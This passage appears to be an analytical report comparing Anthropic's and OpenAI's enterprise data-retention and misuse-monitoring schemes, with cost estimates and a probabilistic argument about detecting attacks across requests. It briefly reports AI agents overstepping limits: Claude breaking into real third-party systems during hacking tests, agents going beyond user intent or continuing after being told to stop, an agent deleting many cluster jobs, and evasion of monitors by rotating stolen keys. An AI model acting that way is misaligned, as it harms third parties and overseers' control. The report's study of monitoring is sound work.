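The June protections were strongest against employees reading records out of curiosity or for gain. They didn't help a customer whose rules forbid disclosure to any outsider, because an authorised review is still a disclosure. Anthropic also decides what gets flagged. Forrester objected that Anthropic sets the scope and sensitivity of its safeguards "without any real public governance structure". The looser wording that Anthropic adopted by July gave customers even less idea of what would be flagged.

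Microsoft had another reason to care who read the records, because Anthropic also sells programming tools. Okemwa raised the possibility that an investigation of flagged text could expose Microsoft's data to a rival. Anthropic promised to use the records only for safety, which ruled out the obvious abuses, but customers mostly had to trust that it would keep this promise, since an access log can't show what a reader remembers.

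The protections could not override court orders. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, a court in The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect ZDR customers because it had never held their data. The order shows how a dispute between other parties can override a deletion date, though an order to preserve records does not require publishing them.

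Technical controls could not reassure customers about the contract either. Anthropic had overridden one negotiated term, so a customer might reasonably ask how long the new promises on access and training would last.

Some critics overstated how much customers lost without knowing it. Lutkus calls the June change quiet and writes that many organisations had set up Fable with ZDR, wrongly believing that Anthropic was keeping nothing. But he also explains that Anthropic's servers rejected requests to Fable 5 from ZDR organisations, so a direct customer could hardly have made this mistake. A business whose software supplier had switched on the model, however, might never have seen the error message or the new terms.

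A firm that refused the June rule could still use Opus 5 under its existing zero-data-retention terms. Opus 5 outscored the Fable class on at least one reasoning test, but the firm went without Fable's strengths in long programming tasks.

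## Anthropic's replacement: records in the customer's cloud, checked by machines

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) lets such a firm use Fable while keeping its records in its own cloud account rather than with Anthropic. When the monitoring software finds something suspicious, the alert goes to the firm's security team.

### One conversation, from request to alert

Suppose an engineer at an insurance company asks Fable 5.2 to fix a script that logs in to forty servers and copies their settings. The company buys Claude directly from Anthropic, uses EFS, and stores its records in S3, Amazon's file storage service.

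Anthropic's classifiers check the request as it arrives, and Fable generates an answer. Under an older ZDR contract, Anthropic would then discard the prompt and the answer, having checked the request only in isolation. Under EFS, it transfers them to the insurer's storage. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. Anthropic must hold the text for some time before the transfer, but Pogorelec doesn't say how long. The insurer would also want to know what happens if its storage rejects the file, since Anthropic would then have to hold the text for longer, lose the record or refuse the request.

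The insurer's own key encrypts the file. Such a key is usually kept in a cloud service that decrypts files only for people and programs the customer has approved, and logs each use of the key. The insurer has to approve Anthropic's monitoring software too. It could presumably withdraw that approval later, but that would end the monitoring, and Anthropic would have little reason to keep offering Fable on these terms.

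The software reads a rolling window of traffic, dropping the oldest records as new ones come in. In September, Anthropic said the software would look for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen or leaked credentials. According to Pogorelec, it can also catch AI agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. The engineer's script is ordinary administration, but it would look like the next step of an intrusion if the same account had spent the past week collecting passwords and asking how to disable logging.

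Pogorelec mentions an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

In September, Anthropic did not specify how long data must be kept, saying only that detection requires storing it for "a meaningful period of time". The best clue is that AWS keeps Fable traffic for up to 30 days for "automated offline abuse detection" and describes the customer's own storage under EFS as serving the same purpose. Thirty days is therefore a sensible assumption, but a customer should get the number in writing, because it determines how much sensitive text has to be stored at any one time. The Stack reported that customers could store the data under their own retention policies, but there must be some minimum, since the software would have almost nothing to compare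 if a customer deleted everything after an hour.

When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert called a Safety Case. (Elsewhere in AI safety, the phrase means a structured argument that a system is safe.) The insurer's security team can fetch the case from its cloud storage or through an API and add it to the system that already collects alerts from firewalls and laptops. A Safety Case contains neither prompts nor answers. This is a sensible precaution because alerts reach more people than the records behind them do. Security staff forward alerts to colleagues, and outside contractors often monitor the queue. An alert that quoted a merger document would show it to people who weren't cleared to read it.

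But an analyst can't tell from the alert alone whether the engineer is an intruder, so somebody has to open the transcripts in the insurer's storage. Abdullahi reports that the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. This arrangement depends on customers following up their alerts.

### Who can read the conversations

The customer can read everything, subject to its own access policies. On the provider's side, only the automated monitoring systems can read the conversations. Pogorelec writes that employees of Anthropic and of the cloud companies cannot review them. This is firmer than Anthropic's September description of EFS, "no Anthropic human review required", which might still allow such a review.

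The restriction applies to the content of conversations. A Safety Case contains none, so Anthropic's staff might still be able to see the cases. They would have a good reason to look, since they would learn more from the same pattern appearing at several companies in one week than any one company could from its own alert.

EFS also bars anyone from using the records to train models or classifiers, according to Pogorelec. Under the June rule, Anthropic could still use them to improve its filters. With EFS, it has to learn about its filters' mistakes from other traffic or from what customers choose to report. This restriction makes EFS more private than the June rule, largely regardless of where the files are stored, but it probably also makes the records less useful for safety.

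### Three parts, which customers can choose separately

EFS has three parts, and Anthropic lets customers turn on the ones they need.

On its page about Covered Models, Anthropic describes customer-controlled storage as an "option" within EFS. If a customer leaves it off, Anthropic or the cloud provider keeps the records instead, so joining EFS doesn't guarantee that Anthropic stores nothing.

Customer-managed keys let a company decide who and which programs can decrypt its files, wherever they are stored, and reverse that decision later. If the company keeps records in its own storage but lets the cloud provider manage the keys, it has some protection against a thief who steals the disks, but it relies on the provider to decide which programs can read the records.

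When a customer turns on fully automated review, its own staff read flagged conversations instead of people outside the company. Under Amazon's ordinary terms for Fable, for example, AWS staff may review traffic that a classifier has flagged, but with fully automated review the flags go to the customer.

A bank would probably want all three parts. A hospital whose contract already permits outside storage of medical records might want only the automated review. A small software company with nobody to investigate alerts might prefer to keep Anthropic's reviewers. None of the three parts changes the model's behaviour, the API price or how many requests a customer can send.

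### What the banks and other companies asked for

Anthropic says it developed EFS with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 customers, from finance and healthcare to telecoms and retail. It spoke with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo took part through the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group of security chiefs from large banks. Anthropic also names Comcast, KPMG, Mastercard, Salesforce and Visa.

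Security teams wanted better monitoring of AI agents. They had long watched employees for signs of theft or sabotage, and an agent with access to company systems poses a similar problem. But they doubted whether Anthropic's automated monitoring would meet the standards regulators set for them. Anthropic responded by sending the monitoring signals directly to customers, who can then check what the software found.

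Companies also did not want to approve a new data vendor, so Anthropic let them use cloud accounts they already had. Firms in regulated industries saw some value in having a person review flags to confirm real misuse and clear false alarms, but the reviewer had to be one of their own employees.

The banks also wanted to know what automated review "can and cannot see". Wells Fargo said, in a statement Help Net Security attributes to the bank's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, that the logs would stay under keys managed by Wells Fargo "while Anthropic operates the detection". The bank had not asked to run the detection itself. FIS, which supplies technology to banks and payment companies, emphasised that flags would go directly to its security team.

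Companies that build products on Claude also have to satisfy their own customers. Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for other businesses, promises them confidentiality and likes to offer new models on the day they come out. It said that under EFS the data would stay in its customer's environment. This arrangement needs permissions between three or four companies, and in September Anthropic was still working on support for such products.

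These statements appeared on Anthropic's own website nearly three months before the public beta. They are good evidence that the design gives large companies what they asked for, but they can't show that the monitoring catches misuse. Pogorelec's report on the beta quotes an endorsement from Cisco's Omar Santos, who also praises the balance between customer control and safety but gives no results.

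The choice of partners explains some of the design, which requires a company to have a cloud account, someone who can manage encryption keys, and a team that can investigate an alert. Large banks have all three, but a law firm with ten lawyers may have none, even though its duty of confidentiality is much the same.

### What had changed by the November beta

In September, Anthropic planned to support EFS on seven services. Pogorelec lists four in the public beta.

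| Service | September plan | November beta | Who runs the monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform (Anthropic's own) | Yes | Available | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Yes | Available | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | Yes | Available | Amazon |
| Claude on Google Cloud | Yes | Available | Google, for the version it manages |
| Microsoft Foundry | Yes | "Coming soon" | Not yet in operation |
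| Claude Code and Claude Enterprise | Yes | Not on Pogorelec's list | – |

Claude Code's absence from the list may mean little, because it can run through an account on one of the other services. The absence of Claude Enterprise, which includes the chat product for a company's staff, is more noticeable.

The last column matters most to a bank that has approved Amazon but not Anthropic. On Bedrock, Amazon operates the safeguards and all the data stays inside Amazon's environment, so the bank doesn't have to let Anthropic's systems read its conversations. Google does the same for the version of Claude it manages.

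This also means at least three companies run the monitoring. Anthropic designed the controls to work the same way everywhere, but it can't check Amazon's results against conversations it doesn't see. If Amazon's system missed a pattern that Anthropic's would have caught, it is hard to see how anyone would find out.

At the beginning of November, the European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's documentation still described customers' own storage and keys under EFS as planned. Less than three weeks later, the beta included Bedrock. AWS warns in the same documentation that features vary by region, so a European company would need to check that its own region has them.

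Microsoft's customers had the longest wait. Anthropic had named Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's equivalent of S3, as one of the places where customers could keep records, but in the beta they could use only Amazon's or Google's storage. A company that relied on Microsoft could get EFS sooner by buying Claude from Anthropic and opening an Amazon account. However, it would then have to approve two new vendors, and avoiding new vendors was one of the reasons for EFS.

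### What it costs

Anthropic does not charge for EFS. The customer pays its cloud provider for storing, writing and reading the records, and for any data that leaves the provider's network (egress).

A firm that sends and receives one billion tokens a day, each a piece of text of about four characters, would produce about 4 GB a day, or 120 GB over 30 days. If an average request and its answer total 10,000 tokens and are stored in one file, the firm would write 100,000 files a day, or 3 million a month.

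The illustrative figures below assume prices of 2.3 cents a month per gigabyte stored, half a cent per 1,000 writes, 0.04 cents per 1,000 reads, and 9 cents per gigabyte leaving the network. These are close to what Amazon has long charged for standard storage in the United States, but prices vary by region and large customers negotiate their own. Anthropic doesn't publish how often its software reads each record, so the table gives a low case, where it reads each record once, and a high case, where it rereads all 30 days of records every day.

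| Monthly charge | Each record read once | Whole window reread daily |
|---|---|---|
| Storing 120 GB | $2.76 | $2.76 |
| Writing 3 million files | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| Reading 3 million or 90 million files | $1.20 | $36.00 |
| Transferring 120 GB or 3,600 GB | $10.80 | $324.00 |
| Total | $29.76 | $377.76 |

Data transfer charges make up most of the high estimate, but cloud companies generally don't charge for moving data between their own services in one region. If the monitoring also runs in the same cloud region, as it can on Bedrock, the totals fall to about $19 and $54.

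The cost depends on how the firm uses the model. If each request were 1,000 tokens, the firm would have ten times as many files, and writing them would cost $150 a month. Scanned documents and images take up far more space than text. The key service and audit logs may add small charges. But even at $1 per million tokens, the firm would pay $30,000 a month for the model, so records would add between 0.1% and 1.3% to that bill.

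Staff time is likely to be the larger expense. Someone has to read the transcripts behind each Safety Case, and an hour of a security analyst's time can cost more than the monthly bill in the low case.

### Who can get EFS, and what they use until then

Anthropic designed EFS for companies with privacy or regulatory obligations. Most companies that handle other people's secrets could claim such obligations, so Anthropic has a lot of discretion over whom to accept. Companies can apply on Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* page, where Anthropic warns that completing the form does not guarantee access.

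Until the replacement is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models under interim ZDR, without storing anything for monitoring. Software therefore has no stored records to search for patterns. Anthropic temporarily accepted for these customers the detection gap that it had introduced the June rule to close.

The permission is mainly for internal business applications. An insurer's staff could use Fable to check claims, but the permission doesn't seem to cover a chatbot for policyholders.

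Anthropic gives no end date for interim ZDR, but AWS says it runs through 31 December 2026 on Bedrock, and GitHub set the same deadline for its customers. After that, AWS will keep all Fable traffic for up to 30 days. A customer that wants the records in its own storage will need EFS working by the deadline.

According to AWS, Bedrock blocks a request and returns an error if an account set to zero retention calls a model that requires storage. If AWS applies this rule in January, Fable will stop working for customers that have kept the zero-retention setting. That is inconvenient, but better than discovering later that Amazon has stored their conversations.

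The timing is less certain for Microsoft's customers, because EFS is not yet available on Foundry and Anthropic can withdraw interim ZDR. A company that builds an important process on interim ZDR should be ready to move it to an older Claude model or accept 30-day retention at short notice.

Anthropic treats Mythos more strictly. The interim offer excludes it, so an approved partner has to accept stored records from the start. Anthropic doesn't say why, but the likely reason is that Mythos has fewer safeguards than Fable, so Anthropic relies more on monitoring afterwards. EFS is for Covered Models, which include Mythos, so a partner might be able to hold its Mythos records itself. The partner would need both approval for the model and eligibility for EFS, and neither guarantees the other.

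### Whether this is zero data retention

Several writers objected to the name. The Business Index's *Anthropic Reverses Data Policy As Customers Push Back Before IPO* (2026) joked that the data was still there and had "just moved rooms". MindStudio's *Anthropic's Zero Data Retention* complained that Anthropic "still reads" the data after the customer has stored it. The Stack pointed out that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor.

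Anthropic defines ZDR by what Anthropic itself keeps, and it can reply that its ZDR contracts never promised more. EFS with customer-owned storage qualifies under that definition. A customer with an old ZDR contract could always save its own conversations for ten years if it liked, and many companies do log their software's traffic.

Classifiers already check each request under the older contracts. EFS adds a second, later check of the request alongside other conversations. MindStudio is right that this happens, but "Anthropic reads it" suggests a human reader, and on Bedrock the checking software is part of Amazon's operation.

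EFS may be more private in one respect than the older contracts, which let Anthropic keep a flagged conversation for up to two years. If Pogorelec's description holds without exceptions, Anthropic keeps no conversations under EFS, flagged or not, and its staff can't read them. This would benefit a security company whose legitimate work often sets off the classifiers. Because the real-time classifiers are still running, such a company should ask Anthropic whether the old exception for misuse has been removed.

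Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* quotes Anthropic as saying at the launch that EFS "gives customers complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". That isn't accurate. A company with an ordinary ZDR contract could decide that no record of a conversation would exist anywhere, but EFS requires a record to exist for the length of the window and requires the customer to let the monitoring software read it. Anthropic also described the storage as "controlled entirely by the customer", which is hard to reconcile with that obligation. The word "zero" is defensible if it describes what Anthropic stores, but a lawyer who sees it in a contract should ask whose storage it refers to.

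How much the difference matters depends on the customer's concern. A company that worried about Anthropic's employees, or about a rival's access to its plans, has most of what it wanted. So does a company that had promised its clients not to store their files with another vendor. A thief who broke into Anthropic would no longer find a month of conversations from many companies in one place. The monitoring system would still be an attractive target because it can read the stored records of every customer it serves, but customers could cut off that access by withdrawing their keys.

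EFS does less for a company that wanted no record at all, because an intruder in the company's own cloud account could now find 30 days of prompts. Many will repeat source code or contracts that the company already keeps in the same cloud, which limits the additional damage. Others will contain things that staff would never have put in a file, such as a manager's questions about how to dismiss someone.

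Courts are the clearest example. If a court orders Anthropic to produce an EFS customer's conversations, Anthropic can produce only any text still waiting for transfer. The other side can demand the conversations from the customer instead. In the US, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must also preserve relevant evidence, so the customer may have to suspend automatic deletion and keep some records well beyond 30 days. Under ordinary ZDR, a customer that kept no logs of its own would have had no such records to preserve.

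A demand sent to the customer is still easier for it to deal with than one sent to Anthropic. The customer knows about the demand, can argue that it is too broad, and can withhold privileged documents, whereas Anthropic would not know which conversations were privileged. Some firms, including American securities brokers, must already keep many of their business communications for years, so another month of records changes little for them. It would matter much more to a law firm that regularly deletes its drafts. To use Claude without creating the extra record, the firm would have to rely on interim ZDR while that lasts, or stay with the models that are not covered.

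## OpenAI's case for never requiring customers to hand over records

OpenAI made such firms a different offer on 19 August 2026, thirteen days before Anthropic announced EFS. It said in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it intended to keep selling its most capable models under ZDR. It also previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), a way to look for misuse across many requests without letting its staff read them. OpenAI did not promise that it would never require a customer to hand over records, and its later documentation allows it to withdraw ZDR from particular customers.

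### Where OpenAI and Anthropic agree

OpenAI accepts the premise of the June rule, that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. According to Axios, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. OpenAI also wants to notice AI agents that keep working after the user has told them to stop.

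On Anthropic's own platform, the June rule had required customers to let Anthropic store their text and possibly have its staff review it. OpenAI said monitoring could work without storage or staff review, and sided with the organisations that said they couldn't accept such terms. It didn't name Anthropic, but few readers can have doubted which company it meant.

In the abstract of his talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues more broadly that safety does not require broad access to users' data. He says encryption and isolated hardware can support strong safeguards without routine human access, and can give customers guarantees they can audit instead of a policy they have to trust.

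Sanchit Vir Gogia, an outside analyst at Greyhound Research, thought the disagreement was narrower than a conflict between privacy and monitoring. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) reports his view that Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case records and the provider to keep only the alert. That was a fair description in August, but a week later EFS brought Anthropic much closer to OpenAI's position.

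### Records in the customer's own storage

In the first form of PSP, the records stay on infrastructure the customer controls. The most detailed public account of the steps is in *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, the consultancy Convective's review of OpenAI's terms and implementation guide.

Suppose the questions in Houze's example come from an account at a software company. OpenAI's classifiers check the first question and the model answers it. PSP then stores the exchange only if a classifier refers it for further checking or a sampling policy selects it. If so, PSP encrypts the prompt and the answer and writes them to the company's storage at Amazon or Microsoft, with an expiry date 30 days later. The company is not allowed to set its storage to delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps only an index entry and a reference to the record's location, not a copy of the record.

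When the later questions arrive, the automated system can look at related records together and detect a pattern. To do this it has to read the actual text, as the monitoring software does under EFS. If the customer uses its own keys, OpenAI can't decrypt a record with its key alone. OpenAI doesn't specify in its announcement whether the software reads the text in the customer's cloud or on OpenAI's machines.

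The customer therefore has a 30-day record here as well. Convective points out that most compliance teams don't picture this when they read "zero retention". A law firm that wanted no record at all would object to PSP as it did to EFS, though it would have fewer conversations to protect under PSP, since EFS also stores the unremarkable ones.

Storing less also gives the software less to compare. Suppose, for illustration, that PSP samples one exchange in a hundred, and an attacker sends 200 requests that all look harmless to the classifiers. PSP would store two of them on average, but about 40% of the time it would store one or none, leaving nothing to compare. OpenAI could sample far more, or take more from accounts that already look odd, and its classifiers could refer exchanges that fall well short of a violation. How well PSP catches a patient attacker depends heavily on these settings,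 and a customer can't judge the settings from the promise that staff won't read its data.

### Records on OpenAI's servers

The second form suits customers that don't want to run the storage themselves. OpenAI said in August that it was still developing this option, in which OpenAI stores the text and the customer controls the encryption keys. OpenAI's staff have no copy of the keys, so they can't open the files. The automated system still scans the content and reports what it finds.

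Convective describes the two forms as different trust models, because in one the provider doesn't store the data, while in the other it stores the data but can't read it. Storage on OpenAI's servers wouldn't satisfy a bank whose contracts forbid it to store client files with a new vendor, even if the bank held the encryption keys.

By late November, OpenAI's API documentation described what appears to be this second form under the name "Private Retention with Private Safety Processing", which had replaced "Eyes Off". As in the first form, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests. It stores them in encrypted logs and excludes them from human review "unless required by applicable law".

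That exception seems to conflict with the August description. If only the customer can unlock the files, OpenAI couldn't review them without the customer's cooperation, even under a legal order. Perhaps the exception refers only to material that OpenAI handles separately, such as suspected child abuse images. Otherwise, OpenAI must have some way to open the logs. Customers have reason to ask which is true, because a promise not to look at the logs protects them less than OpenAI being unable to open them.

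### What each side learns from an alert, and how to appeal

When the system finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity. In the case of Houze's attacker, OpenAI might learn that an account had produced a serious alert about hacking, but not which software the person had asked about. OpenAI's staff don't receive even the flagged text.

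OpenAI says it may use that signal's category and severity to decide whether enforcement is necessary. Enforcement could cut a business off from a model that its products depend on. The business's security team would then have to open its own records and work out what happened.

A customer whose activity was legitimate can appeal and choose what to show OpenAI. A security firm testing a client's network with permission could send the contract and leave out the test results. A law firm may find this harder, because clearing itself could mean sharing the privileged text it joined PSP to protect. The arrangement also relies on honesty, because customers choose which transcripts to share and OpenAI has no copy to compare them with.

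### Suspected child sexual abuse images

OpenAI makes one exception to ZDR that customers cannot turn off. US law requires AI companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI scans images and files when customers submit them. If a classifier detects possible abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for human review. This applies under ordinary ZDR and both forms of PSP.

The exception covers images that may turn out to be innocent, because someone has to look at an image before OpenAI knows whether it is. A children's hospital that sends clinical photographs to the model should plan for the possibility that an OpenAI reviewer will see one. The exception largely doesn't affect customers who send only text.

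### When OpenAI can withdraw ZDR

In its API documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for specific customers after telling them in writing. It can move them to Private Retention, where normally only software reads the stored text. OpenAI's description of the arrangement includes no conditions for this move, such as evidence of misuse, and no limit on how many customers OpenAI may select.

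OpenAI can also impose Safety Retention when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep the conversations that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read them. The rest of the customer's traffic stays under the existing terms. Advance notice is useful when someone has stolen the customer's credentials, because the customer can cancel them. But if the customer's own managers are behind the misuse, the notice gives them a chance to stop or move elsewhere.

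OpenAI's powers are narrower than Anthropic's June rule, which covered every conversation that any customer had with a Mythos-class model. Safety Retention is closer to the exception in Anthropic's older ZDR contracts, which let Anthropic keep flagged text. But OpenAI can still require a particular customer to accept storage on OpenAI's servers or give up a model, so "never" accurately describes only its general policy for eligible customers.

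Moving to one of these arrangements may also limit which API services a customer can use. OpenAI lists 13 as eligible for ZDR, including image generation and speech, but only three as eligible for Private Retention and Safety Retention. Health organisations with the necessary contract can still send patient records to eligible services under either arrangement, even though OpenAI retains data.

### What OpenAI delivered after August

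In August, OpenAI was testing PSP with early customers and planned to begin the rollout and share a technical white paper in September. Convective reports that OpenAI began offering PSP to API customers in phases on 22 September. OpenAI has also produced the white paper, and by late November it was referring customers to an appendix for details of Private Retention.

Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Convective's account of the rollout gives a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or the result of an outside review. A buyer can learn from them where its records would be kept, but not how many attacks PSP would catch in a test or how that compares with software that reads every conversation. Anthropic's announcements of EFS don't show how well EFS detects attacks either.

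Gogia thought the design entirely feasible, since security teams have long worked from signals derived from data they don't read. He expected verification to be the hard part. A customer that keeps the records in its own storage can check its access logs to see when OpenAI's software opened a file. The logs can't show what the software did with the text afterwards, and the model has to process every prompt in readable form, including those that PSP never stores.

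OpenAI's next product addresses part of this problem. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, OpenAI introduced a privacy programme called Private Intelligence on 29 September and announced a pilot of one part, Private Inference, on 25 November. The other part is ZDR with PSP. Private Inference uses confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data in an isolated area that even the machine's operator can't read. Before sending data, the customer's system can ask the hardware for a signed statement of the software running on it, a check called remote attestation. If the statement doesn't match the approved version, the customer's system sends nothing.

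Attestation proves which program is running, but someone still has to verify that the program does only what OpenAI promises, and verify it again after each update. A company that changes its misuse classifiers every week would be asking customers to approve new software every week. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incident handling among the unsolved problems. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) describes Private Inference as an alpha product, open to a small group, with no published price.

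### How PSP compares with EFS

| | PSP, customer's storage | PSP, OpenAI's storage | EFS with customer's storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the records are | Customer's Amazon or Microsoft storage | OpenAI's servers | Customer's Amazon or Google storage |
| What the system stores | Flagged or sampled exchanges, for 30 days | Flagged content and a sample of requests | All conversations in the monitoring window |
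| Who holds the keys | Customer can add its own, so that OpenAI's key isn't enough | Customer, according to OpenAI in August | Customer, if it chooses to manage them |
| Who runs the check | OpenAI's software | OpenAI's software | Anthropic's software, or Amazon's or Google's on the services they run |
| What the AI company learns | Alert category and severity, plus an index of records | Alert category and severity | What the customer reports back, and possibly alerts without conversation text |
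| Availability | Phased rollout to eligible API customers from 22 September | Customers approved for ZDR or a similar control, where OpenAI withdraws it | Public beta for eligible customers from 23 November |

Storage options could determine which system some buyers choose. A company that keeps everything with Microsoft can use PSP but has to wait for EFS, while one that uses only Google can use EFS but has to wait for PSP. Neither system is for consumers. Axios reported that people on OpenAI's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans would keep their existing data settings.

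Google's terms for its restricted Gemini model, which place the abuse-monitoring logs in the customer's environment, are also closer to EFS and the first form of PSP than to the June rule.

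## Does catching serious misuse require stored conversations?

EFS and PSP both store the text of at least some conversations, because some attacks show up only across several requests. This is a good reason to link requests but a weaker reason to keep their text, since a monitoring system could link them by storing something much smaller.

### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose one user in 100,000 is an attacker, and attackers are twice as likely as other users to send a certain kind of request, such as a question about logging in to a server remotely. A single request of this kind is weak evidence, because it raises the probability that the sender is an attacker from 0.001% to only about 0.002%. A company that investigated everyone who sent one would investigate about 50,000 innocent people for each attacker it found.

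Each further request doubles the odds, provided the requests are independent, meaning that the earlier ones don't change how much the company learns from the next. Ten requests bring the probability to about 1%, and 17 bring it past one half. After 20, the odds are 2^20 to 99,999, or about 10.5 to 1, a probability of 91%. A filter that checks each request alone and keeps no record of it would calculate a probability of 0.002% for each of the 20 requests.

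Real requests are rarely independent. If someone sends the same question twenty times, the last nineteen add no evidence, and the probability stays at 0.002%. In an intermediate case, each request after the first might be 1.2 times as likely to come from an attacker, given the ones before it. Twenty requests would then raise the probability to only 0.06%, and it would take 61 to pass 50%.

Often the common cause is the user's job. Suppose that 100 of ten million users are attackers who send only suspicious-looking requests, and that each request from anyone else has a 50% chance of looking suspicious. A system that flags anyone who sends twenty such requests in a row will flag all 100 attackers and about ten other users by chance, so 91% of flagged users are attackers, as before. Now suppose that one user in 1,000 does legitimate security work and also sends only suspicious-looking requests.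 The system flags those 10,000 people too, and the chance that a flagged user is an attacker falls to 1%. Collecting more requests of the same kind doesn't separate the security workers from the attackers, so the company needs some fact that does, such as whether the server's owner agreed to the test.

Dependence can also make the evidence stronger. An intruder's requests to list a network's machines and to test passwords may each look like ordinary administration. But if both concern the same company and come from an account that has never done such work, they could be far more suspicious together than separately. A system that only multiplied separate ratings would miss this.

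### Keeping a score instead of the text

The example of the twenty requests supports linking a user's requests, but not storing the conversations, because the system needs only the current odds that the user is an attacker. After each request, it could double the odds, save the new figure and delete the text. If the requests are independent, that figure holds everything they reveal about whether the user is an attacker.

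A company can discard the text of a conversation and keep the result of analysing it, but Anthropic's published argument does not address this option. When it announced EFS, Anthropic wrote, correctly, that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding the data "instantaneously" was not enough. Its older ZDR contracts already let it keep classifier results, so it could probably have tried a running score without overriding any contract.

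A score would deal with some of Anthropic's own examples. If an attacker sends hundreds of variations of one prompt and the classifiers block most of them, a count of blocked requests is enough to flag the attack. If the classifiers don't block them, the system could keep a fingerprint of each prompt, a short code computed so that similar texts get similar codes. The system could also detect a thief using a customer's key by comparing the volume, hours and subjects of today's requests with last month's, much as a bank does with card payments.

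Someone using a stolen API key is harder to notice when the owner is using it too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks through stolen API keys. His software rotated among the keys so that his requests mixed with those of their legitimate owners. If an ordinary request is 0.9 times as likely to come from an attacker as from anyone else, 132 ordinary requests cancel out the twenty suspicious ones, and a busy company can send that many in a few minutes. Keeping a separate score for each subject would stop the payroll questions from diluting the hacking ones, but a designer would have to choose the subjects in advance.

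The general weakness of scores is that they record only what somebody thought to measure when the request came in. The National (2026) quotes Anthropic on a group of accounts doing research related to chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. One reason Anthropic found the work "less innocuous" was the institution connected with a grant. The name of the virus would probably have raised a score for biological risk, but the score would not have preserved the name of the institution unless someone had already decided that institutions mattered.

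An investigator also can't learn from a score whom to warn. Anthropic could name the kinds of victims in its hacking cases, and in some cases the kinds of files stolen, because it had more information than scores alone.

Intermediate options include keeping a two-line summary of each conversation and storing text only after an account's score passes a threshold. A summary may still disclose confidential information, such as a merger. Waiting for the threshold protects ordinary customers much better, but it loses the early steps of an attack, which may explain the rest.

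### What Anthropic learned by re-reading old text

The best argument for keeping text is that a company can check it again with a better tool, or with one it had forgotten to switch on. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran the traffic of its human-feedback vendors, whose contractors help train its models, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's document, counts about 133 million exchanges by some 50,000 people. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the log of their flags, so a running score would have been blank for all eleven months.

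Anthropic still had transcripts, so it could have a newer model, Sonnet 5, look through them. It could not have done this with only scores. The model flagged 62 transcripts that were not part of deliberate safety testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in these.

A second episode involved tests of Claude's hacking ability. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents where Claude had broken into real third-party systems, and disclosed them on 30 July 2026. In August, it found a fourth incident, from January, among transcripts the search had missed.

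These discoveries support storing text, but they don't particularly support storing it for 30 days. With a 30-day limit, Anthropic would have had about a tenth of the contractors' traffic left to review, and nothing from January. Both sets of transcripts came from Anthropic's own operations, where it could keep records as long as it liked without breaking a promise to a customer.

The second episode also shows that storing conversations achieves little if nobody reviews them. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic noticed the break-ins only in a large retrospective review, which events at OpenAI had prompted. Anthropic already had the evidence in its files by then, in one case for half a year.

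An Anthropic employee whose AI use the company was not logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. That agent started other agents, one of which deleted many jobs. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record. The damage was enough to reveal the incident, but explaining it required stored text.

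### Attacks that Anthropic caught across requests

Anthropic's August Risk Report covers events up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In a passage that Axios quotes, Anthropic called 30-day retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic also said it had seen attackers use a customer's compromised account or API key to target that customer's own systems, data, employees or customers. It said it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time.

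This is the most direct evidence for the June rule, since it covers real attacks and what a check of single requests would have missed. The blogger considers it the usual argument for keeping logs in any security programme, and more grounded than the talk of bioweapons and large campaigns. It also complicates the idea that safety conflicts with customers' interests, because the customers were the victims.

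The account leaves out details that affect how strongly it supports storage. "Several" could be three or thirty, and "over time" could mean an afternoon or a month. A running score also combines information from multiple requests, so Anthropic would have to show that scores had failed in these cases, or would have. On the other hand, if the text exposed the attackers, the victims were probably customers with ordinary retention. Thieves also steal keys from ZDR customers, and similar attacks on them may have gone unnoticed.

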